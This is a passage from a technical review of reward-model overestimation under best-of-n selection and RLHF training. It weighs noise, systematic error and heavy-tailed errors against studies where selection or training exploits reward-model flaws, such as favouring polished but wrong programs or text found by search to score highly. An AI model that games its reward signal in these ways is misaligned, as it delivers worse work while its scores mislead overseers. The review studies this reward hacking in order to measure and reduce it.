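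Coverage is measured by the excess mass at level M, written E_M, which is the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds M times the reference policy's probability, summed over all responses. Sriraman and Block prove that the loss in win rate from best-of-n is at most of order n·p + E_n, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that for any method there are cases in which the loss is at least of order M·p + E_M, even with the most favourable M. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor. By the same standard, the loss from InferenceTimePessimism can exceed that of the best available method by any factor, even with the best β.

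### Why the two results differ

The two theorems don't contradict each other, because they bound different kinds of error and measure loss differently. A fixed squared error can come from small errors on many responses or large errors on a few. In the worst case for budget n, the error is √n·e on a fraction 1/n of responses, so an adversary can make the errors rarer and larger as the budget grows. Pairwise error measures only how often the rankings disagree. A lost comparison also counts the same whether the chosen response is slightly worse than its rival or disastrous.

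In the five-answer example with model A and n = 100, the chosen answer's expected true reward is 0.29, compared with 0.31 for a random answer, but its win rate is 52%. As n grows, true reward falls to 0.10, about a third of the average. The win rate never falls below 50%, because the policy gives answer 1 half the time, and answer 1 is worthless, so answer 5 beats it. For a user who could be harmed by a very bad answer, the win rate is a poor measure because it doesn't reflect how far true reward falls.

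A small squared error in the reward model does not imply a small pairwise error, nor the reverse. If a tenth of the responses are excellent and the rest are almost as good as each other, tiny errors can scramble the order of the rest. Sriraman and Block show that the pairwise error can then be at least 20%, however small the squared error is. They also prove that when true rewards have no upper limit, the loss of expected reward can be any size even if the pairwise error is small. Their optimality result therefore gives no general guarantee about expected true reward.

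The disagreement mostly disappears when answers are either right or wrong. Expected reward and win rate are then equivalent up to scale, and the average and largest probability ratios are equal for a comparator that draws evenly from the correct answers. Huang and colleagues mostly used such tasks in their experiments, and they suspect this is why their method often had no statistically significant advantage over best-of-n. The dispute matters most for tasks such as open-ended writing, where quality varies by degree. For these tasks, the choice of method depends on whether the developer cares how much better one response is than another or only which is better.

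In both papers, best-of-n is vulnerable to reward hacking at large n. The error term grows with n, as √n·e in one and n·p in the other. "Optimal" in the second result means best-of-n with the right n, which depends on the reward model's error and the policy's coverage. Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that separates the number of candidates from the strength of selection. It draws n candidates, keeps the top 1/M by score and returns one of those at random. Its guarantee keeps improving as n grows.

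The variant draws from the top 10% of scores when it is applied to the five answers with model A, M = 10 and a very large pool. That group is 60% answer 3, 35% answer 4 and 5% answer 5, so the expected true reward is 0.685, slightly higher than best-of-n achieves at any budget. With M = 100, the variant chooses equally between answers 4 and 5, and the expected true reward is only 0.25. The developer no longer has to limit n, but still has to decide how far up the ranking the scores are reliable.

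## Which account fits the errors of real reward models?

Independent noise can explain why a real reward model overrates the response it selects, but not why the selected responses get worse in some experiments as n grows. The clearest declines on real tasks come from reward models that consistently give higher scores to the wrong kind of response. Studies have found little sign of the heavy-tailed errors that could also cause a decline, but few have looked far enough into the tail to detect them.

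### Small proxies and a gold reward model

In 2022, Gao and colleagues studied how true reward changes under strong selection. Human labels for enough responses would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They used this gold reward model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses from the policy under test, then trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the comparisons. Finally, they selected responses with each proxy and recorded the winner's proxy and gold scores.

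Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n. If the policy's average gold score is 0, the winner's average gold score is close to

d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve starts with slope α, peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at d = α/β. For instance, α = 1 and β = 0.25 would put the peak at d = 2, which corresponds to a budget of about 147. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for budgets up to 1,000, and then used it to predict the gold scores for budgets up to 60,000. The predictions were accurate.

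β shrank smoothly as the proxies grew, so larger proxies held up better under strong selection. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

### What the two constants measure

With independent normal noise, the gold and proxy scores would both rise almost linearly with d. In the normal model, the winner's expected true reward is ρ·s·m_n above the mean, and m_n is almost proportional to d. The ratio m_n/d is 1.28 at n = 2 and 1.33 at n = 1,000, so the gold score would be about 1.3·ρ·s·d and the proxy score about 1.3·s·d. Gao and colleagues accordingly attribute the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score to noise. This split is only rough, because a straight line fitted to their proxy scores poorly predicted those at higher budgets.

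The term βd² has no counterpart in the normal model. Gao and colleagues think it mostly reflects the proxy's failures outside its training distribution. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy might keep scoring longer answers higher even after extra length stops helping.

However, the candidates came from the same policy as the training data, so the highest-scoring responses were rare in that data but not absent. The 90,000 comparisons contain 180,000 responses, of which about 180 would rank in the top 0.1% for their prompts and only about three in the top 1/60,000. The proxies were therefore trained on very few examples of the responses that best-of-n selects at those budgets.

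The regression formula implies that independent normal noise alone cannot make the gold score fall, and the theorem of Gui and colleagues extends this to every independent error with a concave log density. Heavy-tailed errors could make it fall, as could normal errors that are larger for worse responses. The fitted curve alone is not enough to distinguish these causes from a failure outside the training distribution.

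The rising part of the curve is just as ambiguous. In the earlier length example, a fixed preference for a feature unrelated to quality produced the same selected value and shortfall as normal noise. Gao and colleagues similarly expect a proxy to behave much like a noisy one if it relies on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it.

### Errors without noisy labels

The gold reward model always chose the response with the higher gold score, so these labels contained no random mistakes. Khalaf and colleagues tested the effect of adding such mistakes. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from another gold reward model. In half of the runs all the labels were correct, and in the other half a random 25% were wrong. Each proxy then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

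True reward sometimes rose and then fell even when all labels were correct. This pattern was stronger with wrong labels and with less training data. In some runs, true reward declined from the start. In others, it fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large budgets.

Random mistakes in the labels do not change which response a proxy should prefer. If the gold reward model would choose response A with probability P, reversing a random quarter of the labels changes that probability to 0.25 + 0.5P, which is above 50% whenever P is. The mistakes do harm because, in a finite training set, they make some features look better than they are by chance. The proxy then overrates those features every time it scores a response.

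### Accuracy is not the shortfall

Of these two experiments, only the one by Gao and colleagues put proxy scores and true rewards on roughly the same scale. They set both averages to zero for the reference policy, so the gap between them is zero at n = 1 and any later gap comes from selection. The gap was almost the same for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, even though the larger policy gained less from selection.

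Most later studies measure only whether the selected answers are correct. In the largest, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. If accuracy falls while the proxy score rises, the shortfall must be growing, whatever the units, but if accuracy rises, the shortfall could be growing, shrinking or negative.

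| Study | Measure of true reward | Responses per prompt | What the study measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Gold reward model | Up to 60,000 | Selected value and shortfall |
| Khalaf and colleagues | Gold reward model | 12,600 | Selected value |
| Gui and colleagues, five tasks | Correctness | 32 | Selected value |
| Gui and colleagues, mathematics | Correctness | 256 | Selected value |
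| Yano and colleagues | Correctness | 10,000 | Selected value and spread of scores |
| Kwa and colleagues | None | Not applicable | Tails of the scores |

### Selection that makes programs worse

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on a public collection of responses from four language models. The collection covers mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, programming and instruction following, with about 500 prompts for each. For each of the 65 pairs of task and reward model, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses with the average accuracy of all 32.

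The top four were less accurate than average in six pairs, all on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems. The second column of the table shows how often the reward model ranked a correct program above an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best budget | Accuracy lost between the best budget and n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 points |
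| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 points |

The losses for InternLM2-1.8B and Skywork-Llama-8B are small enough that they could be due to chance. Of the others, only Eurus-7B peaked above n = 1. With Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, adding even a second candidate made the selected program worse on average.

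Independent errors cannot do that, however heavy their tails. Suppose the errors for a correct and an incorrect program are independent draws from the same distribution. The difference between the errors is equally likely to favour either program, and the correct one has the higher true reward, so it must score higher at least half the time. The same argument applies to the runs in which Khalaf and colleagues saw true reward decline from the start.

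A systematic preference for polish is a better explanation. The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and were more likely to have valid syntax, define the requested function and include documentation. But these are only correlations, and all six reward models scored the same collection of programs, so they do not prove that polish raised the scores.

The harm also depended on which language model wrote the programs. Eurus-7B's top four were 13 points more accurate than average for programs by Llama 3 8B, but 12.7 points less accurate for programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five reward models also helped with some language models and did harm with others. This would be expected if polished programs are more likely to be correct when they come from one model but less likely when they come from another.

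Ordinary ranking accuracy was enough to find most of these failures. Gui and colleagues tried to predict where a smaller budget would clearly beat n = 32 on new prompts, and scored each predictor on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The accuracy of the top four scored 0.983 and pairwise accuracy 0.972. The spread of the highest scores did worse than chance, at 0.355. So the reward models that failed here were poor at ranking programs in general, although a reward model can in theory rank well overall and fail only at the very top.

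### Changing only the reward model's input

Gui and colleagues also ran a controlled test on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote 256 answers to each problem, and the Tulu-3 8B reward model scored the same answers in several formats. When it scored the question and answer together, accuracy peaked at n = 64 and was 0.5 points lower at n = 256, a difference that could be chance. When it scored the answer alone, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.8).

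The answers were identical in both formats, so the whole difference came from the reward model's scores. But the answer-only format both removed the question and presented the answer as a message from the user. When the researchers kept the normal chat format and replaced the question with a note that it was omitted, accuracy peaked at n = 96 and did not clearly decline afterward. When they attached answers to the wrong questions, accuracy peaked at n = 16, again without a clear decline. The unusual chat format may therefore have mattered more than the missing question.

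A preference for long answers did not cause the failure. In the answer-only format, the top 1% of answers were shorter than the rest and less likely to have a clearly marked final result.

Gui and colleagues tested four reward models on MATH-500 and GSM8K, with and without the question, and this was the only clear decline in the 16 combinations. A stronger reward model, Skywork Qwen3-4B, was still improving the choice on MATH-500 at n = 256 when given only the answers. However, Yu and colleagues observed reward hacking on GSM8K with other models.

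### Do wrong answers have noisier scores?

In the tail account, accuracy can rise and then fall if correct answers have a higher average score but incorrect answers have a larger variance. Yano and colleagues found this pattern in 71% of cases.

The last three columns of the table cover only the problems on which Yano and colleagues found reward hacking. Over the whole dataset, however, accuracy with the four reward models in the table was still rising at the largest budget.

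| Reward model | All, n = 32 | All, n = 512 | All, n = 8,192 | Hacked, n = 32 | Hacked, n = 512 | Hacked, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 35.5% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 26.1% | 17.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 37.3% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RB2 | 31.5% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 17.4% | 5.7% |

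Rising overall accuracy can therefore hide large declines on some problems. The researchers chose the second group for its declines, so the table shows how large the declines were but not how common they are. With 10,000 answers per problem, the highest-scoring answer is also selected in more than half of the draws at n = 8,192, so the result for a single problem depends heavily on that one answer. Reward hacking was especially common with RAMO, a reward model not in the table.

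The larger variance of incorrect answers may be less dangerous than the normal model implies. Yano and colleagues give detailed statistics for six reward models on three combinations of dataset and language model. In 12 of these 18 cases, the scores of incorrect answers were skewed towards low values. A wrong answer with an extremely low score adds to the variance, but best-of-n never selects it, so the spread of the highest scores matters more than the overall variance.

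### How heavy are the tails?

Incorrect answers directly show the error distribution, because they all have the same true reward and any variation in their scores is error. Yano and colleagues had the language model Pythia 12B answer MATH problems and fitted several distributions to the answers' scores. For the incorrect answers scored by Skywork Qwen3-8B, a normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test on 9% of problems. The heavier-tailed Student's t distribution did no better, while a skewed normal distribution passed on 41%. These errors seem to be more skewed than heavy-tailed. But the fit depends mostly on ordinary scores, so the test could miss a few extreme errors.

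Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of reward model scores. Starling-7B's scores for 16,000 responses by Llama 7B-chat were approximately normally distributed, as were the scores a smaller reward model based on Pythia 1.4B gave to 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling-7B's scores for random tokens were harder to classify, because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail.

They also used an automated search to find text with a very high Starling-7B score. The best result scored 2.24, against a baseline of 0.33 for Llama's own responses. That score is not very extreme, and Llama would almost never generate the text. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so others may score higher.

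Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, since a heavy tail in the errors could in principle cancel one in true reward. Light-tailed scores also do not show that selection is safe. Starling-7B's scores for Llama's chat responses were close to normal, yet it ranked only 38.7% of program pairs correctly, so using it to choose between two programs was worse than choosing at random.

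Kwa and colleagues suggest that the decline seen by Gao and colleagues came from errors related to true reward, so selecting for a large error might favour features that make a response worse. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open models they tested.

### Human labels for high-scoring responses

Correctness tests cannot cover tasks such as open-ended writing, and a gold reward model may share the proxy's mistakes. Human ratings of the selected responses would avoid both problems, but recent studies that collect ratings do not always use them to measure the shortfall.

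*IntelliAsk* (2026) comes close to measuring how much a reward model overestimates the chosen output. The project trained a reward model to judge research questions by effort, evidence and grounding, and its judgments agreed with human annotators more than 70% of the time. The researchers then generated 16 questions for each of 300 prompts and computed best-of-n results. Annotators inspected the samples to check whether the scores matched the actual quality, but this check was illustrated with selected examples and did not produce an average difference between the winner's score and its quality.

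*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected human ratings from 1 to 5 and compared them with reward-model scores for responses that people rated about equally. This is a useful test of how well a reward model separates close candidates, but it can't show whether the scores are too high overall. It uses rank correlations, which would be the same if every score were ten points too high.

### How well does each account fit?

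The selection-on-noise account predicts a positive shortfall, as Gao and colleagues found, but independent noise with light tails can't explain any of the declines. Where accuracy keeps rising, the errors could be independent noise or a fixed preference unrelated to quality.

The calibration account's formula for the shortfall holds for errors of any kind, so the account cannot fail in the same way. The experiments can instead test the shape of the calibration curve. In 59 of the 65 pairs that Gui and colleagues tested, the top four responses were at least as accurate as the average response, which is a good sign for best-of-n at moderate budgets. But none of the correctness studies converts scores into predicted accuracy, so they do not show how much the reward models overrate the responses they select.

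The evidence for the tail account is mixed. There is little evidence of heavy tails, and unequal spreads are common but have not usually lowered overall accuracy. Tests with 32 responses per prompt cannot settle the matter, because a defect limited to the top 0.1% of scores would change accuracy by at most about three percentage points at n = 32 but could lower it much more at n = 1,000.

Systematic error best explains the failures in programming and the effect of the chat format. It is a less certain explanation for the gold-model experiments, where researchers have not identified the features that the proxies overrated.

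Researchers could separate noise from systematic error more directly by training the same reward model several times, with new annotators and random seeds, and scoring the same responses with every version. Averaging the scores would largely cancel the errors that differ between versions and leave the errors that all versions share. Khalaf and colleagues already have proxies from four random seeds and gold scores for the same responses, so a first test would need no new labels, though it would not detect mistakes in the gold reward model.

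Measuring the tail requires human ratings of the highest-scoring responses. With 500 prompts and 10,000 responses to each, the top 0.1% of scores contains 5,000 responses, and annotators could rate all of them on an absolute scale. If they rated responses at random instead, they would need to rate about 5 million to find the same number from the top. Converting the proxy scores to the annotators' scale would also require ratings from a separate set of prompts. The shortfall would then be the average difference between the winner's converted score and its human rating.

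## Does the same adjustment apply when a model is trained against the reward?

When developers train a language model against a reward model, the overestimation depends on the average of an exponential instead of a maximum. If the errors are normal and independent of true reward, Jensen's inequality accounts for exactly half of the trained model's shortfall. The corresponding adjustment is infinite if the errors are heavy-tailed. Both results apply to the best possible policy for a given objective, which reinforcement learning often does not reach.

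### From the maximum to the exponential

For a fixed prompt, the usual training objective for a policy is

(average score of its responses) − b · (divergence from the reference policy),

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and b is a positive number that sets the size of the penalty. This objective has a unique optimum, which Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*, call the exponential tilt. It multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by exp(S/b), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The value of the objective at the optimum is

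b · log E[exp(S/b)],

where the expectation is over the reference policy's responses. This quantity is close to the average score when b is large and approaches the highest possible score as b shrinks to zero.

The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality this value is at least the average score. As with best-of-n, that is true even of a perfect reward model. To isolate the effect of errors, we can subtract the optimal value for a model trained on true reward. If S = R + e and the error e is independent of R, the expectation of exp(S/b) is a product of two expectations, and the difference is

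b · log E[exp(e/b)].

This is the Jensen adjustment for training, and it cannot be negative if the errors average zero.

As in best-of-n, adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. Changing the unit so that every score doubles also leaves best-of-n unchanged, but in training it is equivalent to halving b, which doubles the pressure toward higher scores.

### Half of the shortfall

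In the earlier normal model, true reward has mean μ and variance τ², and the independent error has variance σ². For a normal variable X with mean zero and variance v, log E[exp(X/b)] = v/(2b²). The Jensen adjustment is therefore σ²/(2b).

No, the shortfall is twice the Jensen adjustment. Weighting a normal distribution by exp(x/b) raises its mean by v/b, where v is its variance, and leaves the variance unchanged. Because exp(S/b) = exp(R/b) · exp(e/b), the weighting shifts true reward and error separately. The trained policy's average true reward is therefore μ + τ²/b, and its average error, which is the shortfall, is σ²/b.

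The other half of the shortfall is regret, as in the identity for a fixed pool. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out that the proxy and true objectives contain the same divergence penalty, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so their difference for the trained policy is the shortfall. The proxy optimum exceeds the best attainable true objective by σ²/(2b), the Jensen adjustment, and the trained policy falls below that best value by b times its divergence from the policy that training on the true reward would have produced. Karczewski and colleagues prove that for jointly normal rewards and b = 1, this divergence is half the variance of the difference between the rewards. For general b it is σ²/(2b²), so the regret is also σ²/(2b).

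Independent noise moves the policy further from the reference, and this regret is the resulting extra penalty. The average true reward, μ + τ²/b, does not depend on σ, so a model trained on true reward with the same b would average no higher. In best-of-n with a fixed budget, however, the same noise lowers the true reward of the chosen response.

Errors that depend on true reward require a more general result. Mroueh proves that if errors average zero under the reference policy, the shortfall is at least b · log E[exp(e/b)], where the expectation is over the policy that would be optimal for true reward. This lower bound can be negative if the reward model underrates the responses that this policy would favour.

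### Training and best-of-ten at equal divergence

The penalty b has no counterpart in best-of-n, but the two methods can be compared at the same divergence K from the reference policy. In the normal model, K = s²/(2b²), where s² is the variance of the scores. Solving for b gives

shortfall = (1 − ρ) · s · √(2K),

where ρ is the reliability. The best-of-n formula is the same with m_n in place of √(2K). The gain in true reward changes in the same way, from ρ·s·m_n to ρ·s·√(2K).

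| Budget n | Divergence (nats) | Factor for best-of-n, m_n | Factor for training, √(2K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

When both variances equal 1, training to the same divergence as best-of-ten requires b = 0.84. The expected true reward and the shortfall are then each 1.18, compared with 1.09 for best-of-ten. The shortfall is larger because training reaches a higher reward-model score at the same divergence, and the true reward rises in the same proportion.

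Mroueh's bound limits the increase in the average of a normally distributed score to s·√(2K) for any policy at divergence K, and the exponential tilt reaches this limit. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that best-of-n matches the tilt exactly for only one family of score distributions, in which scores have an upper limit and become exponentially rarer below it. Beirami and colleagues also showed that the divergence formula used in the table can be much too high for a policy with few possible answers. In that case, the comparison allows the trained policy more divergence than best-of-n actually uses.

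### When the adjustment is infinite

If the errors are heavy-tailed, E[exp(e/b)] is infinite for every b. For example, the density of Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom falls like 1/e⁴, while exp(e/b) eventually grows faster than any power of e. With an infinite expectation, the training objective has no maximum and the Jensen adjustment is undefined. The best-of-n version of the adjustment is still defined because the expected maximum of ten such errors is finite.

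Laplace errors with scale 1 are a borderline case, because the exponential average is finite only if b is greater than 1. In the earlier example where half the answers are correct, the trained policy's accuracy is 1/(1 + e^(−1/b)). This rises towards 73% as b falls to 1, and best-of-n levels off at the same 73%. For b below 1, the objective again has no maximum.

A real language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so the average is finite. But it may depend almost entirely on a few responses with extremely high scores that are too rare to appear in any sample of practical size from the reference policy.

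Kwa and colleagues prove that a divergence penalty gives no protection when the score distribution is heavy-tailed, because some policy has an average score above any chosen level and a divergence below any chosen level. Their proof constructs such a policy by making extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose that scores under the reference policy follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, so that about one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that raises this probability to 1% increases the average score by about 15, with a divergence of 0.15 nats, less than that of best-of-two. Raising the threshold to a million and lowering the policy's probability of exceeding it to 0.001% gives about the same increase in score, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

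The other responses keep their relative probabilities, so the average true reward barely changes if true reward is bounded. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". They also show that a language model can produce any such distribution of responses with suitable token probabilities, so the result applies to language models too. This outcome can't occur with light-tailed scores, because the possible increase in the average score shrinks to zero as the divergence does. For a standard normal score, a divergence of 0.15 nats allows an increase of at most 0.55.

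Another of their theorems shows that if true reward has no upper limit, and true reward and error are independent and light-tailed, average true reward under the optimal policy grows without limit as b shrinks to zero. This follows from the factorisation above, because independent error doesn't affect the distribution of true reward under the tilt. The tails must in fact be lighter than any exponential, because Laplace errors count as light-tailed under the paper's definition, but no optimal policy exists for them when b is small.

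Independence matters more than it may seem. In a counterexample from the same paper, true reward is standard normal. The error is zero unless true reward is between −1 and 1, where it is normal with variance 4. The errors average zero at every level of true reward, but nearly all very high scores come from the middle band. At b = 1 the trained policy has an average true reward of 0.46, compared with 1 for a model trained without error. As b shrinks, this average never grows beyond 1. (The paper gives a limit of 0 for selection above a rising score threshold, but higher true reward still makes an extreme score more likely within the band, so that limit is 1 too.)

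These theorems establish which policies exist, but training may never reach them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase score and divergence together than to reach an enormous score close to the reference policy. Their search for high-scoring text supports this for one reward model. If a Llama policy returned the best text they found in 1% of its outputs, its average score would rise by about 0.02 and its divergence from the reference policy by 13 nats.

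### Reinforcement learning against a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using the same gold reward model and proxies. With d again the square root of the divergence, the trained policy's average gold score was close to

d(α − β log d),

which peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). This formula must fail near zero, where its slope is infinite. A single value of α worked for proxies of every size, while β shrank as the proxies grew.

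PPO needed much more divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Some changes to a policy increase its divergence without affecting either score, and a training run makes many of them. The two methods looked more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score. PPO had a larger gap between the scores at first, but later reached a higher peak gold score.

Most of these runs had no divergence penalty, so b was zero and the formula σ²/b gives an infinite shortfall. The measured gap was finite because training stopped long before the optimum. A bound in terms of the divergence K is more useful here. If the errors are normal under the reference policy, Mroueh's inequality applied to the error alone limits the shortfall of any policy to σ·√(2K), whatever the training method. The bound is loose for PPO because PPO diverges from the reference policy more than it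 needs to.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at a given divergence, as the theory predicts. Under the normal model, a share ρ of that increase should be true reward, but the gold score did not measurably improve at the same divergence. The penalty therefore widened the gap between the two scores and otherwise had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

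### Does retraining the reward model remove the noise?

A developer can collect new comparisons from the trained policy, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. Splitting a run of length d into k rounds then gives a final gold score of

d(α − β log d + β log k).

The gain, β·d·log k, comes entirely from the β term. Retraining doesn't change the α term, which they associate with noise, so on this argument it fixes the failures that cause a decline but not the ordinary overestimation.

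In the normal model, that conclusion holds only if every reward model makes the same errors. Suppose instead that training runs for k rounds, each using a new reward model with independent errors of variance σ². Each round starts from the last policy, with a penalty of k·b for leaving it. The exponential weights multiply, so the final policy weights each response by exp(average score/b), where the average is over the k reward models. Its average true reward is still μ + τ²/b, but the last model's average error falls to σ²/(k·b). Four rounds would cut the shortfall to a quarter. The distances do not add up because independent errors push the policy in different directions. Real reward models trained by the same procedure probably share some errors, so the benefit would fall between these two cases.

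In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a small Pythia policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. The best method pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted from the original policy each time. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, but the gains faded after three rounds and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four. Pooling also gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first, so the experiment does not separate the effect of fresh errors from that of a larger training set.

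In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the divergence passed about 200 nats. Best-of-n would need roughly 10^87 candidates to reach that divergence. Runs that continued from the previous policy instead of restarting had trouble recovering from this kind of damage. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it samples from the reference policy for every prompt.

### Errors that matter for training but not for selection

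Policy-gradient methods such as PPO raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average. In a simplified version, each response i has its own adjustable parameter, and its probability p_i is proportional to the exponential of that parameter. Without a penalty, each step changes the parameter in proportion to

p_i · (S_i − average score).

The exponential tilt changes the same parameter by S_i/b, regardless of the response's probability. Policy-gradient training therefore learns slowly about rare responses, and about all responses if the scores hardly vary.

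Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that as the variance of the scores shrinks, the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. A reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly is therefore always optimal for best-of-n, but training against it can be slow if its scores vary little.

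One test of this used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and a gold reward model. One proxy kept the gold model's ranking but compressed the differences between scores, giving a variance of 0.11. Training against it raised true reward more slowly than training against a proxy with a variance of 0.63 that ranked only 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. Early in training, one imperfect proxy even raised true reward more than the gold reward did. High variance doesn't guarantee a good reward model, though, because noise also increases variance. In another experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy score, but it was too inaccurate for true reward to rise as much.

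*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies individual reward errors by their effect on policy gradients. Overrating a response does almost no harm within a limited training time if the policy is unlikely enough to produce it. Underrating a mediocre response can help, because training first shifts probability toward a common response with a fairly good score and can stall there before the policy finds a better one.

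Partial credit can cause this kind of stall. Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint started out much easier than the other, giving half a point for each sometimes led the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only fully correct answers let it learn both. When the constraints were about equally hard, both schemes tended to work. In best-of-n, an answer with half a point could never beat a fully correct one, and half points would help whenever the pool contained no fully correct answer.

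Wahi's five-answer example, in which model A overrates the two rarest answers, shows how far training can depart from the adjustment. Under the exponential tilt, average true reward is at most 0.67 for any b, and it falls to 0.10 as b shrinks to zero, because the policy concentrates on the nearly worthless answer 5. In the simplified policy-gradient version, the excellent answer 3 starts out 32 times as probable as answer 5, so its parameter initially grows about 23 times as fast. The policy stays concentrated on answer 3 for a long time, and average true reward reaches nearly 0.9. With enough further training, the policy would still concentrate on answer 5.

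## Can the overestimation be corrected, and does that change the choice?

A developer can remove the average overestimation from the winner's score, but a more accurate score does not by itself produce a better response. If the developer shrinks every score for a prompt towards the average by the same factor, the average overestimation can drop to zero, but the same response still wins. To get a better response, the developer has to change the ranking, the selection rule or the budget.

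### An honest value for the same winner

In the earlier normal example, where true reward and error both have variance 1, halving every score's distance from the mean lowers the average score of the output chosen from ten from 2.18 to 1.09, which matches that output's average true reward. The selection regret is still 0.45.

The corrected score can still affect other decisions. Suppose a system should send a question to a person unless its best answer is worth at least 1.5. The typical winner's raw score meets this threshold but its corrected score does not, so using the corrected score would send the question to a person.

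The developer can estimate the multiplier by having people rate several responses to each of many prompts. For each prompt, the developer subtracts the average rating from the ratings and the average score from the scores, then regresses the ratings on the scores across all prompts. The slope estimates the reliability ρ. Random mistakes in the ratings make the slope less precise but do not bias it. But if the calibration curve bends at high scores, a straight line fitted to ordinary responses will give the wrong value for the winner.

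Two reward models can provide an estimate of the reliability without ratings. If their errors are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between their scores within a prompt equals the reliability, which is 0.5 in the example. Errors that the models share raise this correlation, so the reliability is overestimated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the scores have a correlation of 0.75, and the corrected score of the best of ten is 1.63 instead of 1.09.

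### When shrinkage changes the choice

Shrinkage can change the winner when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a language model judge gives a random score with variance 4 around a response's true reward. It scores response A once and gives it a 3. It scores response B 16 times, with an average of 2, so the noise variance of that average is 4/16 = 0.25. If true rewards have a standard normal prior, the posterior means are

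- A: 3 · 1/(1 + 4) = 0.6
- B: 2 · 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6.

The raw scores favour A, but B is better with a probability of 84%.

For such pairs, choosing the higher raw score gives an expected true reward of 0.32, and choosing the higher posterior mean gives 0.40. Always choosing the candidate with the higher true reward would give 0.56. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that using posterior means never makes the choice worse on average if the prior is correct. Any rule that chooses based on the scores has an expected true reward equal to the average posterior mean of the candidates it chooses, so always choosing the candidate with the highest posterior mean maximizes expected true reward.

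*Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) studies boxes whose hidden rewards come from one unknown distribution. Each box shows its reward plus normal noise of known size, which can differ between boxes. If the noise is the same size for every box, the box showing the highest number is the best choice. This can fail when the noise isn't normal. For example, if rewards are +1 or −1 and the noise is +10 or −10, a box showing −9 is better than one showing 9, because the first holds +1 and the second holds −1.

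When the noise is unequal, picking the highest number can be arbitrarily worse than the best choice. Suppose 1,000 boxes hold exponentially distributed rewards that average 1, and the number shown on each box is exact except on seven boxes, where it is extremely noisy. One of those seven almost always shows the highest number, so picking it gives an expected reward of about 1.05. Picking the highest number among the other 993 would give about 7.5.

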